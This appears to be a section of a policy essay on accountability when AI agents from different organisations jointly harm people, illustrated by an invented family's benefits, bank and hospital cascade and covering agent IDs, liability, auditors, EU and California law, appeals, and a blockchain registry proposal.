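Dispersed control can be better at bringing out information that an actor would rather keep quiet. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching its old records after the attack on Hugging Face, a separate company that had made the attack public. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, it might have dealt with the attack privately and never started the search. Several regulators can also compare what a company tells each of them. But answering to too many bodies can be a burden if a company spends its time satisfying their separate demands.

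People can also leave an organisation. Robodebt's victims had only one benefits agency, whereas a bank's customers can move their money without waiting for a court. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively. A borrower who finds a better lender takes some business from the one that refused her, but she still doesn't know why it did, and the next applicant may get the same refusal.

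## Ways to hold a decentralised arrangement to account

An invented family has a daughter with severe asthma. Their town uses an AI agent to manage benefits, their bank uses another to manage credit, and the hospital uses a third to schedule treatment, each from a different supplier. In March the mother receives 1,800 in back pay. The town's agent wrongly classifies this as a permanent rise in her monthly income and stops the family's housing benefit. The bank's agent detects that a regular payment hasn't arrived and cancels their overdraft. Their health insurance payment then bounces, so the hospital's agent cancels the girl's next two appointments. The town's agent treats the missed appointments as a sign that she no longer needs her disability support, and stops that too.

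Only the first step contains an obvious mistake. The bank can show that a payment was missing, and the hospital can show that the insurance had lapsed. The mother might spend weeks tracing the problem from the hospital to the bank and then to the town. No one is required to explain the combined result to her or able to reverse all of it.

Most proposals for such cases supply one part of accountability as Bovens defines it, such as information, a forum or consequences. They also rely on a central body, though usually for much less than control over the decisions.

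### Knowing which agent did what

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that training agents to behave well isn't enough, and that external systems are needed too. They propose linking each agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a number plate links a car to its driver. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, which could connect any helper agents it creates to the original. Certificates attached to the ID could state which tools the agent can use or how often a person reviews its actions. Existing login tokens each work with only one service, so they can't connect what an agent does at a bank with what it does at a hospital.

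An ID is useful to an investigator only if there are records to go with it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes what happens when agents from different organisations interact and nobody can combine their logs. It suggests that each organisation sign its own part of the record with a cryptographic mark that anyone can check, and that a shared identity system connect the parts. A signature commits the organisation to one version of the record, though not necessarily a true one, so the bank couldn't quietly replace an embarrassing log after the family complained.

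This gives a forum the information it needs to start asking questions. It also requires an issuer of identities that everyone trusts, and outside closed networks there isn't one. Reid and colleagues point out that the technical standards are mature, but that a company that issues IDs to its own agents has no incentive to issue them to agents that people run on their own computers. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Someone with that many agents could have them vouch for one another.

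Payment networks have made more progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. This presumably works because Mastercard already sets the rules for everyone in its network.

Identification also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked activity logs could help attackers choose victims. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold people's names and reveal them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. They don't specify who could ask for a name or on what grounds. A legislature or court would probably have to decide that.

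### Making someone pay

Liability imposes consequences by making someone pay for the harm. The developer of the town's agent could have tested how it handled back pay, and the town could have had a person confirm each decision to stop a benefit. Suppose the test would cost the developer 50,000 once, while staff checks would cost 10,000 in each of 200 towns, or 2 million in total. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to run the cheaper test. But if the developer warned its customers about back pay and one town ignored the warning, that town should probably pay.

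If several organisations contribute to the same harm, the law can let the victim claim the full amount from any one of them, as with the partners in a DAO. That organisation then has to recover the others' shares, which would be much easier to calculate with common records.

A new EU directive on product liability, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some complex cases they can presume that a product was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses. The family might have a claim under the directive if the girl had a serious attack because she missed treatment, but not for the lost benefits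 or the overdraft.

Even where the law covers financial losses, few families would pay a lawyer 10,000 to recover 3,000. Robodebt's victims recovered money through a class action, which works only if many people know they have the same complaint.

Chaffer and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for high- and moderate-risk agents, with lower premiums for safer ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that data on how often human reviewers reject an agent's actions could help set these premiums.

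Insurance works best when failures are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs 2 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and cover them with an annual premium of 20,000 per hospital. If all the hospitals use the same faulty model, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe 2 billion in a single year, which is equal to a century of premiums. A government would probably have to back insurance against shared failures, as some do for nuclear accidents, and make sure that everyone bought it.

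### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor can question a company on behalf of people who lack the time or expertise. The main objection is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing customers.

TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, sold privacy certificates to websites. Chan and colleagues report that it often did none of the checks it claimed. They also cite evidence from 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

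The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a system in which factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI agent.

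California has chosen milder safeguards. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organisations can accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must also stay free of the company's control and report changes in their funding to the legislature each year. The state can suspend or withdraw their recognition.

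Another law signed that day, AB 1405, covers audits that check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be able to sell or carry out these audits from January 2029, and the public will be able to report misconduct. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

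A ban on payment by results prevents the crudest pressure on auditors, but a company can still pay a strict auditor in full and hire a more lenient one the next year. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would deal with this better, but SB 813 requires neither. The law also asks auditors to propose their own tests and methods when they apply for recognition. This could encourage better tests, but it could also let companies look for the easiest one. A draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee examined would have reduced that risk by creating a state commission to publish common standards.

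SB 813 doesn't oblige any company to hire an auditor. An early version gave companies a strong incentive by offering civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the version that passed, a court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to treat it as decisive. This is better for people harmed by a certified system, because they can still sue, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), sees the two laws as preparation for compulsory audits.

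### What governments can check

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem of who pays the auditor by letting the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also demand documents and access to the model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

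The United States has relied more on companies' own promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but they write the plan themselves. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is weaker still because it has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

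| Measure | What it makes checkable | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Whether recognised AI auditors are competent and independent | A state agency | Loss of recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Whether registered auditors follow rules on conflicts of interest | A state agency, helped by reports from the public | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
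| California's 2025 transparency act | Whether large developers publish and follow their own safety plans | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documents and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | None in law |

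None of these measures would help the family much, because they deal with models, developers and auditors, while the harm came from the combined actions of three agents. All three agents could run on well-documented models from companies that had passed every audit. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make a related criticism of AI law in general, that governments have divided it into subjects such as data protection, product safety and competition without a shared account of who is responsible for what.

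### Appealing and leaving

Some existing rights let people challenge a decision themselves. Under the EU's data protection law, someone can ask for a human review of a decision that software made on its own, if it has a legal or similarly serious effect. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling is particularly useful when several organisations are involved, because the scoring company can't avoid responsibility by saying that the lender made the final decision.

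The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part AI played in certain decisions, including some on credit and public benefits. But the EU has postponed its main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027, so the right may be of little use until then.

The timing of an appeal also matters. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. If the town had done this, the mother could have explained the back pay while she was still receiving the benefit. The bank would have seen no missing payment, and the hospital would have had no reason to cancel anything.

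People also need a way to appeal. Chu (2021), in *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems*, argues that someone who complains about a system needs an identity outside it. If the town's agent had locked the mother's account on suspicion of fraud, she could not have used an appeal form inside it. Chu proposes digital credentials that people keep themselves, such as a college diploma that an employer can verify without contacting the college. The mother could use a signed payslip in the same way to prove that the 1,800 was back pay. She would still need a tribunal that could make the town act on that proof.

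Individual appeals may not fix the cause of a mistake. Suppose the town's agent makes the same mistake about 400 families and 20 of them appeal successfully. The town could correct those 20 cases and go on using the agent. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that laws based on individual rights are poorly suited to harm that becomes visible only when many cases are viewed together. A tribunal could do more if it had to publish its rulings and could order the town to look for similar cases.

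Customers who can switch provider have some power to impose consequences of their own. The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services, which probably include many rented AI systems, a right to move their data to a competitor. From January 2027 it generally bans charges for doing so. The town could then credibly threaten to replace a supplier that wouldn't correct a fault. The town would need to keep the old supplier's logs, or evidence that past victims need might disappear when the contract ended.

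Britain's bank-switching service moves a customer's account and regular payments within seven working days. The banks compete, but one central body runs the service and sets the rules for all of them. With a service like this, the family could leave their bank more easily than their town, though the next bank's agent might turn them down for the same reason.

### A registry without a regulator

Chaffer and colleagues propose ETHOS, a scheme to supply information, judgement and consequences without a central regulator. It would record every AI agent in a global registry on a blockchain and assign each one to one of four risk tiers. Agents with unacceptable risks, such as those for warfare or mass surveillance, would be banned. Agents used in medicine, courts or finance would need strict audits and constant monitoring. Customer-service agents would need bias checks and would have to tell people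 they were dealing with AI. Makers of personal assistants could mostly certify their own products.

Sensors, software and users would supply information about how an agent behaves. Validators would each deposit tokens and vote on whether the information was accurate. Those who judged well would earn a reward, and those who approved false information would lose tokens. If an agent broke a rule, a program could automatically cancel its certificate or freeze its use. A DAO would set the rules, giving experts more votes on their subjects. Paid jurors recruited online would settle disputes.

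It is much less clear who would correct the registry. A blockchain preserves false entries as well as true ones, so someone has to be able to declare that the validators were wrong. Suppose honest validators have deposited 10 million. A company whose agent earns 50 million a year could deposit slightly more than they did, outvote them and clear its agent of wrongdoing. It would lose that deposit only if someone could overrule the majority.

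In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million from an early DAO on Ethereum. Developers proposed changing the blockchain's rules to return the money, and most of the network agreed. Those who objected kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. So people can correct a supposedly unchangeable record, but the victims had no court to appeal to, and victims of a smaller theft would have found it much harder to persuade a whole network.

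ETHOS would also have trouble enforcing its rulings. A program can take tokens that a company has deposited, but it can't make a hospital treat a child. Losing a certificate would be a serious penalty only if most organisations refused to deal with uncertified agents. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced a decision that jurors on Kleros, an online service, had made in a rent dispute. An arbitrator first had to put the decision into a form that the court could recognise, and enforcement still depended on the state. The proposed ban on agents that carry out mass surveillance would be even harder to enforce, because governments are their most likely users.

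Chaffer and colleagues also consider giving highly autonomous agents a limited legal status, like that of a company, so that an agent could itself be liable. A developer could then put a risky agent in a legal shell with little money. If the shell held 100,000 and the agent did 5 million of damage, victims could lose 4.9 million unless insurance covered the difference. Chaffer and colleagues see dangers in the idea and recommend discussing it before anyone tries it. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme and that its parts may not work together. The registry and signed records would probably be more useful as tools for an ordinary regulator than as a replacement for one.

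### The family's case with these mechanisms

Now suppose the town, bank and hospital all use registered agents and keep signed records. A national law also lets an ombudsman demand these records when someone complains, and order temporary repairs while investigating. The mother complains to the hospital because she noticed the problem there, and the hospital has to pass her complaint on.

The ombudsman puts the records in date order. They show that the town's agent stopped the housing benefit on 3 March because of a rise in income. The bank's agent cancelled the overdraft on 12 March because of a missing payment. The hospital's agent cancelled the girl's appointments on 20 March because of unpaid insurance, and the town's agent stopped the disability support on 2 April because she had missed those appointments. The mother's payslip shows that the first reason, the rise in income, was wrong.

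| | Without the mechanisms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Who can find out | Possibly the mother, after visiting all three organisations | The ombudsman, by joining their records |
| Who must answer | Each organisation, for its own step at most | The town for the original error, and the bank and hospital for acting on its effects without asking the family |
| Who can put it right | Each organisation can reverse its own step if it chooses to | The ombudsman can order all three to reverse their steps |
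| Who pays | Mostly the family | The organisations, their suppliers or their insurers |

Someone needs the authority to follow the whole chain, because the existing EU rule would not have been enough here. It requires an organisation that corrects someone's personal data to tell those it gave the data to, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. But the town told the bank nothing. The bank's agent drew its own conclusion from a payment that didn't arrive, so the town could correct its file without the bank ever hearing about it.

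The town can pay the benefits it owes, the bank can restore the overdraft and refund its charges, and the hospital can rebook the appointments. Chan and colleagues propose tools for undoing an agent's actions, which could speed up these repairs. But if the girl has already had an attack, the system can offer only medical care and compensation.

The ombudsman might also notice that 30 other families had similar complaints. Reid and colleagues describe how an organisation can watch all its own agents closely and still miss a wider pattern they belong to. Each bank would see only a few missing payments. The ombudsman could trace them to one town's agent, require the town to check every recent case, and warn other towns that use the same supplier.

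These powers would create a new danger, because an official who can read a family's benefit, bank and medical records together to help that family could also help a government watch its critics. The law could leave the records with the three organisations until someone complained, limit each search to that complaint, and let a court see a list of every search. The ombudsman would be a kind of central authority, but couldn't set benefits, grant loans or choose which AI models anyone used.

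The ombudsman would also depend on every agent in the chain having an owner the law could reach. Suppose the town's agent had got the false income figure from an unregistered agent that someone ran abroad under a false name. The town could still restore the benefits, but the records would lead only to the false name, and the foreign agent could send the same kind of false figure to another town.
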